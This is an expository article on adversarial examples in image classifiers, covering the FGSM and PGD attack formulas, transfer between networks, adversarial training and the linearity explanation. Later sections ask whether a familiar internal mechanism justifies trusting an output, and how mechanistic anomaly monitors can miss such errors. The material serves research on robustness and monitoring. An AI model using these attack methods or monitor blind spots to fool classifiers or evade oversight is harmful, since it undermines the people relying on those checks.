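# Adversarial examples: when a familiar internal mechanism gives a wrong output

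## Adversarial examples and the networks they fool

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known examples are photographs altered to fool an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then puts the picture in a wrong category, often with high confidence. Speech recognition, text classification and malware detection have the same weakness, as Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) describe in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, but most of the literature covers attacks on image classifiers.

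### The panda image

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a photograph of a giant panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern to the photograph that looks like coloured static when magnified. The result looks like the same photograph, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

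To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). GoogLeNet takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so its input has 150,528 of these numbers, or coordinates. Goodfellow and his co-authors changed each coordinate by at most 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, one brightness level out of 255.

The largest change an attacker may make is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). It means nothing until one also states how to measure the size of a change. The measure in the panda example is the max norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. If δ is the list of changes, then

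‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|).

Under the max norm, an attacker may change every coordinate at once, as long as none moves by more than ε. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so small changes to many coordinates add up. Moving all 150,528 coordinates by 0.007 gives a max norm of 0.007 and a Euclidean norm of about 2.7.

The budget is an imperfect stand-in for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to label attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories. The budget was 8/255, which is common for that collection. In this small study, people gave the original label only about 90% of the time, and the researchers concluded that roughly a tenth of the attacked images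 no longer fitted their labels. Those images are not adversarial examples in the sense defined above, though benchmarks count them as such.

### From pixels to a score

Most of these classifiers are feedforward neural networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction, from input to output. Each layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed.

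If units only computed weighted sums, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. So each unit also applies a non-linear function to its total, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5 has a total of 4 − 3 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the inputs 2 and 3, so it outputs 1.5. For the inputs 1 and 3, its total is −0.5, so it outputs 0. A whole layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of constants.

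The last layer produces one score for each category, and the label is the category with the highest score. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the "confidence" figures in the panda example. They depend only on the scores, and nothing guarantees that an answer with 99% confidence is right 99% of the time.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct answer. In the most common version, it is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct category. The loss is about 0.55 at 57.7% confidence in "panda" and would be about 4.6 at 1%. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss on the training images.

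An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the weights fixed and vary the picture. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all 150,528 entries in a single backward pass through the network.

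### Two attacks that use the gradient

Goodfellow and his co-authors made the altered panda with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here x is the original image, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient. The attacker raises each coordinate by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. The method ignores the size of each gradient entry because the max norm limits each coordinate separately, so changing one with little effect doesn't reduce how far the others can move. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits after this change, but one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

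A gradient describes the loss only near the image, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many short ones. The attacker takes a small step in the FGSM direction, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Whenever the total change to a coordinate exceeds the budget, the attacker sets it back to the limit. Bartoldson and his co-authors, for instance, started from a random point and took ten steps of 2/255 each within a budget of 8/255.

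In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how well PGD finds the worst image within the budget by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated, far worse points might exist where such a search would not find them. A failed attack is therefore evidence, but not proof, that an image is safe within the budget.

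### Discovery, and the puzzle of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers and named them. They searched for the smallest change, in the Euclidean norm, that would move an image into a category of their choosing. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. In one set of pictures of unrelated objects, the network AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. These results contradicted the common assumption that a network which classifies new photographs well must also classify a photograph the same way after a tiny change, since such a change does not turn one object into another.

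The damage from a perturbation depends far more on its direction than on its size. One of their small digit networks made no errors on its training images. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel raised its error rate to 100%, while random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set would then almost never contain one, but one would lie close to virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They also described the network's output as a highly non-linear function of its input. Later writers, including Machado and colleagues, credit them with the hypothesis that extreme non-linearity is the cause, though they did not quite claim this in the 2013 paper. In *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon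 in Artificial Neural Networks*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) point out that the pocket hypothesis does not explain why a classifier would have such pockets, and that later work found adversarial examples filling whole regions of the input space rather than isolated points. Two better-known explanations followed, one attributing adversarial examples to the networks' linear behaviour and the other to patterns in the data that are useful for prediction but fragile.

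An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a surprising effect that researchers call transfer. Szegedy and his co-authors split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network, with the same shape as the first network, on the second half. Then they altered test digits until the first network misclassified them all, and fed those digits to the other two.

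| Network receiving the digits | Errors, smallest perturbations (about 0.06) | Errors, perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | Errors, random noise of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network (the target) | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different shape, same training images | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same shape, other training images | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

All three networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. Perturbations only just large enough to fool the first network thus transferred weakly to the other two, while enlarged versions transferred strongly.

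The last row is puzzling because the first and third networks had no training images in common. If each network's errors were accidents of its own training, a perturbation tailored to one should have affected the other little more than random noise does. The networks must share something, either in what they learned or in how they compute, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for it. Transfer also matters in practice because an attacker with no access to a network can prepare the attack on a substitute.

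### How robust the best classifiers are now

The main defence is adversarial training: at each step of training, the developers perturb the images so as to raise the loss, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and his co-authors did this with FGSM and cut one digit network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and stated the aim as a formula,

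minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ within the budget,

where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. Their best CIFAR-10 network in 2017 classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

Scores have risen since, but they remain below ordinary accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The best CIFAR-10 entry classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack at a budget of 8/255 and 93.6% without an attack. The best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the leading entry scores 62.12% under attack at the smaller budget of 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024)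 reached a higher score, 71.0%, at the same budget by training a network with a billion weights on about a billion images.

The leaderboard's newest entry is from 2024, and researchers still treat classifiers of that generation as the state of the art. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined four of them, which scored up to 62.3% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. They used an image generator to produce pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures generated to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 85% of the time. Adversarial training makes a classifier more stable near natural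 photographs, but these pictures were not small modifications of any photograph.

### Why the mechanism matters

Nobody can test a classifier on every input it might receive. If each of the panda photograph's 150,528 coordinates can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, the photograph has up to 3^150,528 variants, a number with more than 71,000 digits, and they would all look alike to a person.

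Evaluators therefore look for a reason to extend their findings to inputs they did not test. One tempting reason comes from inside the network. Suppose a model has behaved well on a large sample of inputs, and researchers have identified the internal mechanism that produced the good behaviour. If they can see the same mechanism handling a new input, it seems natural to expect the same good behaviour.

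Adversarial examples allow a direct test of that argument. The correct answer is known, the output is wrong, and each altered image has an almost identical original that the network gets right. Researchers can compare how the network processes the two images. If the same mechanism produces both the wrong answer and the right one, a familiar mechanism is not enough to justify trust in an output. If the processing differs, the test does not refute the argument, and checking the mechanism might also detect the attack. The result depends partly on what counts as the same mechanism.

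## What it can mean for two inputs to use the same mechanism

Researchers have no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism in a neural network. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes the task of flagging outputs that a model produces "for unusual reasons", and calls finding a formal definition "arguably the biggest part of the problem". Experimenters instead choose a set of trusted inputs, assume that the model handles those normally, and test whether it handles a new input in the same way. The result therefore depends on both the model and the trusted set.

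Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a mechanistic explanation always concerns a particular behaviour on a particular range of inputs. For example, an explanation of how a language model copies a name in one kind of sentence may not explain how it answers factual questions.

"The same mechanism" can mean at least five things, listed here roughly from coarse to fine: the same weights, circuit, effective path, activation pattern, or activation values. Two inputs can share a mechanism in one sense but not in another.

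### Weights, circuits and paths

All inputs to a trained network pass through the same weights. In this sense the panda photograph and its altered copy use the same mechanism, but so do photographs of a panda and a bus. The weights determine the function from inputs to outputs, so identical images always get the same label. Knowing only that a new image passes through these weights doesn't help predict its label.

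A circuit is a subnetwork that reproduces a given behaviour on a stated set of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) treats the network as a graph, whose nodes may be single units or larger components, and a circuit as part of that graph. To test a circuit, researchers hold everything outside it at fixed values, such as zero or an average, and check that the output stays close to the full network's. If one circuit passes this test on two inputs, the rest of the network matters little for either of them. The two outputs can still differ, because the circuit's output depends on its input. For example, a known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year, so its answer depends on the year given.

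Researchers usually judge circuits by their average performance, which can hide large failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. One of these handles sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model must name the recipient. The researchers replaced the signals from outside the circuit with signals from other sentences, in a million combinations. They measured how far the circuit's predicted probabilities differed from the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. Many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. Another of the three circuits, which completes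 years, did better, and its most likely output matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

Agreement on one input is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit could match the full model on that input while computing a very different function. This matters for adversarial examples because they lie very close to inputs that researchers have already examined. Hadad and colleagues extracted circuits from image classifiers by the usual method of testing on sample images, then checked whether each circuit's output stayed close to the full network's throughout a small neighbourhood of those images. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits passed. A slower method that proves agreement at every step produced circuits of similar size, and all of them passed. Without such a proof, a circuit that accounts for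 the clean image may not account for the altered one.

Finding two different circuits also doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example of a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components feed into an "exclusive or", written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The network always outputs x₂. One component computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, which combine to give x₂ as well. The first component alone forms one circuit, and the other two form another. The circuits share no components, yet both match the network on every input.

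Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar redundancy in real language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a single copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections. But connections found for one group of words also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did detect a real difference in small networks trained to switch between two rules. So to show that a clean image and its altered version use different mechanisms, researchers would need to test each image's circuit on the other image, as well as compare the circuits' connections.

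An input's effective path consists of the neurons and connections that contribute most to the predicted class. Researchers find it by ranking contributions and keeping the largest. Two inputs with the same path draw most of the support for their label from the same neurons and connections. The sizes of those contributions can still differ, and so can the many small contributions left out of the path, so the path does not determine the score. Because a path ends at the predicted class, an adversarial example that changes the label cannot have the same path as its clean version, and researchers can only measure how much the two paths overlap.

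### Activation patterns and linear regions

A ReLU unit in effect multiplies its total by 1 or by 0, and the activation pattern is the list of these ones and zeros for a given input. Let D be a table with the pattern along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A network with one layer of ReLU units then computes

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂),

where W₁ and b₁ are the weights and constants of the ReLU layer, and W₂ and b₂ those of the output layer. Only D and x vary from one input to another. As long as the pattern stays the same, D is constant too, and the output is a fixed weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant. Deeper networks work the same way, since each further layer adds another fixed table of weights and another table of ones and zeros. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, prove the result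 for any depth, and *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) contains a short derivation.

Inputs that share a pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides, because the condition for each unit to be on or off is a linear inequality. The region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. So if a clean image and its altered version share a pattern, every blend of the two shares it too, and each class score changes at a constant rate along the line from one image to the other.

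Inputs that share a pattern also share a formula, including the weight on each pixel value and the direction in which a score rises fastest. They can still get different labels, because the label depends on the formula's value, which can differ from one input to the next. Singla and Feizi calculate how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example, and they allow for that example to lie either inside the image's own region or outside it.

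Many writers use "activation region" and "linear region" interchangeably, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the two can differ. For example, if every unit in some layer is off, switching units in earlier layers doesn't change the output, so several activation patterns share one formula. Having the same pattern is therefore sufficient but not necessary for having the same formula. Definitions of a linear region also vary. Some definitions in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) require a region to be in one piece, while another allows separate pieces with the same formula.

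Requiring identical patterns is strict, because a single unit that is on for one input and off for the other puts them in different activation regions, even if their formulas barely differ. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices of the input space for networks trained on MNIST digits. They found roughly half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 regions in one slice for a network with 60 units.

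### An example with two units

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to check by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1), output = h₁ − h₂.

A positive output means "yes", and any other output means "no". Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when x₂ is above 1.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Formula in force | Output | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
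| (1, 0.4) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2x₂ − 1 | −0.2 | no | no |
| (1, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2x₂ − 1 | +0.2 | **yes** | no |
| (1, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2x₂ − 1 | +2.0 | yes | yes |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ | +1.5 | yes | yes |

When both units are on, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 2x₂ − 1. This is positive whenever x₂ is above 0.5, so the formula gives the wrong answer for x₂ between 0.5 and 1 and the right answer elsewhere. The input (1, 0.6) is an adversarial example for (1, 0.4) with a perturbation budget of 0.2 in the max norm. Both inputs have the same activation pattern and formula as (1, 1.5), for which the network gives the right answer.

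The input (0, 1.5) switches h₂ off, which puts it in another region with a different formula, but the network still gives the right answer. So in this network, we can't tell whether an answer is correct by checking whether the pattern has changed.

Two inputs can have the same activation pattern but different effective paths. The network subtracts h₂, so h₂ supports the "no" for (1, 0.4), while h₁ supports the "yes" for (1, 0.6). A researcher would therefore report the same mechanism for both inputs when comparing activation patterns, but different mechanisms when comparing effective paths.

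Equal activation values are the strictest of the five requirements. If every unit in one layer has the same value for two inputs, all later layers receive the same numbers and the outputs must be equal. The correct answers can still differ, as they do for (−1, 1.5) and (−0.3, 0.8), which both give h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0. If the values are only close, the outputs can differ too. Between (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.6), each unit's value changes by only 0.2, but the two changes add up to 0.4 in the output, which is enough to reverse the answer.

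### The clean version or the predicted class

Anyone who calls a mechanism unchanged needs to say what they are comparing it with. It could be the mechanism that handled the clean version of the same input, or the one that normally handles inputs of the class the network now predicts. These comparisons can give opposite results.

Lowering the first coordinate of the input (−0.3, 0.4) by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 gives (−0.5, 0.6). For the original input, both units are on and the output is −0.2, a correct "no". For the altered input, h₂ is off and the output is +0.1, an incorrect "yes". The altered input's activation pattern differs from the original's but matches that of (0, 1.5), for which "yes" is correct. A monitor that checked only whether each "yes" came from a pattern typical of correct "yes" answers would not flag this error.

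In practice, a monitor usually has no access to the clean version, because an attacker submits only the altered image. It must compare that image with trusted examples. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a monitor of this kind around a different notion of sameness. They make many small random changes to the trained weights and record how the loss on each image responds, treating the network's original answer as correct. If two images depend on the same parts of what the network has learned, their losses should rise and fall together. To a first approximation, the covariance of the two losses is

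gᵀΣg′,

where g and g′ are the gradients of the losses with respect to the weights, and Σ describes the spread of the random weight changes. The researchers use the correlation, which removes differences in scale. Two images can have perfectly correlated losses and still have different outputs.

For image classifiers, one version of the score averages an image's correlation with the trusted images in each class and keeps the highest average. An image can therefore get a good score by resembling some familiar class, even if the network doesn't handle it as it handled the clean version.

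They also tested whether the correlations could separate adversarial images from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, images grouped mainly by class, but within each class the clean images and those altered by PGD formed separate subgroups. Whether the adversarial images looked unusual thus depended on how finely the images were compared. A variant that examined all the test images together ranked a random PGD image as more anomalous than a random clean image about 98% of the time, compared with 88% for FGSM and 50% for guessing. These were standard attacks designed to fool the classifier, so the figures do not show how well the monitor would detect attacks also designed to evade it.

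### Changed outputs and wrong outputs

Not every changed output is wrong, and an output can be wrong even if altering the input didn't change it. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of a successful attack. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered input, f the network's answer and c the correct answer.

- Prediction change: the network's answer differs from its earlier answer, f(x′) ≠ f(x).
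- Corrupted instance: the network's answer differs from the correct answer for the original input, f(x′) ≠ c(x).
- Error region: the network's answer differs from the correct answer for the altered input, f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

The two-unit network can separate them. Here the changes to the input vary in size, and the last three columns show whether each change counts as a successful attack.

| Change to the input | Network's answer | Correct answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
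|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) to (1, 0.6) | no, then yes | no, then no | success | success | success |
| (1, 0.6) to (1, 0.7) | yes, then yes | no, then no | failure | success | success |
| (1, 0.4) to (1, 1.1) | no, then yes | no, then yes | success | success | failure |

The definitions agree if the network is right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region definition in general, because it is the only one that guarantees a mistake without further assumptions. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually can't measure errors this way, since nobody has labelled the altered inputs. Benchmarks use the original labels instead, even when an altered image no longer fits its label. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*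 (2019) describes a stricter version of the error-region definition, which also requires the correct answer to stay the same, as the definition of an adversarial example does.

The correct answer depends on the task, not the network, so we can't tell from internal measurements whether an output is wrong without some further assumption about the task. Suppose the correct answer in the two-unit example were "yes" whenever x₂ is above 0.5, rather than above 1. The weights, the activation patterns and the values of h₁ and h₂ would stay as they are in the table, but the network's "yes" for (1, 0.6) would be correct.

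## The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier's scores are nearly linear in the input, and that an attacker can easily shift a linear score that depends on many inputs. Earlier researchers had guessed that extreme non-linearity was the cause. If the linear explanation is right, the network needs no special processing to get an adversarial example wrong, because the error comes from the same formula that gives the right answer for ordinary images.

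### How small changes add up

Take a classifier that computes a linear score, s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and answers "yes" when s is positive. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under the max norm, the attacker can choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and ε. The largest increase comes from raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε:

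δ = ε · sign(w), which shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and ε is 0.25. The change to each pixel then adds only 0.005 to the score, but together the changes add 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score into a probability of "yes". If an image has a score of −2, the perturbation raises the score to 1.92 and the probability from about 12% to about 87%.

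Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because most of their contributions cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the typical shift is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The aligned perturbation is √n times as effective for n inputs, which is 28 times for MNIST and about 388 times for GoogLeNet's 150,528 inputs. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise did little damage.

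### One formula for every input

The linearity explanation applies exactly to logistic regression, which passes a linear score through the logistic function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. The gradient of the score is the weight vector w at every point, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the limit ε. The attacker adds one fixed pattern to every digit of one class and subtracts it from every digit of the other.

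This model has no hidden units to switch on or off, so it applies the same formula to every digit, clean or perturbed. The formula was right on 98.4% of ordinary digits but wrong on nearly all the perturbed ones, so its accuracy on ordinary digits was not a good reason to trust it on perturbed ones.

The same attack worked on larger models. The softmax classifier in the table computes one linear score per digit. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, so its scores are piecewise linear, like those of a ReLU network.

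| Model | Images | ε | Errors under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The last row shows a radial basis function (RBF) network for contrast. This network gives a high score only to inputs close to a learned centre, and the score falls with the squared distance from it. A linear score keeps rising as the input moves in the direction of the weights, however far it gets from any real digit. The attack still fooled the RBF network more than half the time, but the network's average confidence fell from 60.6% on clean digits to 1.2% on its mistakes.

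The models differ in the same way on pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues gave each kind of model 10,000 images of random static and counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, the softmax classifier on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

RBF networks generalise poorly, however, and the deeper versions the researchers tried to train had high error rates even on the training images. They concluded that the linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool. This part of the argument has not held up well, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) points out that later classifiers that behaved less linearly were no more robust.

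### Transfer under the linear explanation

Under the linear explanation, a perturbation made for one network raises a second network's loss whenever it has a positive dot product with the second network's gradient, and it fools that network if it is also large enough. The exact point therefore hardly matters. If adversarial examples instead occupied tiny isolated pockets, one network's pockets would rarely coincide with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a maxout network's scores along the FGSM direction for one digit and found that the scores changed almost linearly with ε and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of ε.

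This explains why a second network errs, but not why it often picks the same wrong class. To account for the shared class, they suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, which would explain why perturbations transferred between networks that shared no training images.

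"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by making adversarial digits for the maxout network and showing them to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. Among digits that both models being compared got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The RBF network matched the maxout network 54.3% of the time and the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. Two models that spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time.

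The researchers took the RBF network's agreement with the softmax classifier as a sign that even the RBF network behaves partly linearly. But some digits look alike, so any two classifiers will tend to confuse the same pairs. The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is therefore better evidence for the linearity hypothesis than either figure alone. The researchers acknowledged that the hypothesis leaves some shared mistakes unexplained. In the non-robust features account, adversarial examples transfer because different networks all learn the same fragile patterns in the data.

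### From linear models to deep networks

For deep networks the explanation is a hypothesis. Any smooth score f obeys the approximation

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

when δ is small enough. The question is whether a perturbation large enough to change the answer is still small enough for the approximation to hold. The error is at most the length of δ times the largest change in the gradient within that distance of x. So the approximation is good if the gradient stays nearly constant around the image.

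Goodfellow and colleagues expected networks to behave mostly linearly because designers favor linearity. Designers choose ReLU and maxout units because their linear behavior makes them easy to train, and they tune older kinds of network to stay mostly in their linear range. The main evidence was the success of the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step based on the gradient at a single point. That evidence is indirect, because one step can also succeed on a curved function if it happens to end on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

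*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in trained networks, an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, and treats this as refuting the linearity explanation. But the formulas may barely differ between regions, in which case the gradient stays nearly constant. The paper also reports more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions, which is harder to reconcile with the explanation.

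### Theorems on random networks

Mathematicians have proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for networks with random weights, as they have before training. The idea is easiest to see for a single linear score w·x. Let w be a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, and let the input x have length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input, so w·x is also typically only about 1 in size. Moving x a distance of 1 along or against w changes the score by 1, so a step of roughly that length can reverse the score's sign. That step is only 1/√d of the input's length, or about 0.26% when d = 150,528.

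*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that a network with one layer of hidden units and random weights behaves much the same way. With high probability, its score at x is about 1 in size, its gradient has a length of about 1, and the gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d. The score therefore falls at a nearly constant rate over a downhill step of about 1, which takes it past zero. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but each of the many units contributes so little that the jumps stay small in total.

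Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They assumed that

- the weights are independent draws from Gaussian distributions,
- the input is fixed before anyone draws the weights,
- the sign of a single output gives the class, and
- the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width.

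Then, with probability at least 1 − p, one gradient step reverses the sign, and the length of that step relative to the input is at most

c · √(log(1/p)/d).

The constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee weakens for deeper networks. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples.

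Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. They showed that the network has to be nearly linear only along the gradient direction, rather than in every direction around the input. The chance that one step in that direction succeeds tends to 1 as the input dimension and the width grow.

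Proofs for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, took longer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that these networks have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance and without a method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that a single gradient step of nearly the smallest possible length finds one with probability at least 95%. The proof requires a fixed depth, layers not much wider than the one before, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

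These theorems don't settle whether the same is true of trained networks. A random network has no task and so no correct answers, so the theorems are about changed outputs rather than wrong ones. Training also changes the weights, which may affect the gradient's length and how constant it is. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a result about trained networks under narrow conditions. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training adjusts only that layer's weights. All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, and the dimensions outside it far outnumber the hidden units.

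Gradient descent changes a unit's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs. If those inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. An attacker can exploit that part to change the network's answer with a small perturbation perpendicular to the subspace, even though the perturbation moves the input no closer to the other class. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones during training, makes the network more robust. Real images lie only roughly in such a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, and the rest account for 5%.

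### The boundary-tilting objection

The best-known objection to the linear explanation also centers on weights in directions along which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable.

They began with the role of dimension. The shift w·δ grows with the number of pixels, but the score w·x grows at the same rate if the typical weights and pixel values stay the same, so their ratio stays constant. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. At each size they trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Both versions misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. Fooling them on 99% of digits required perturbations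 with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

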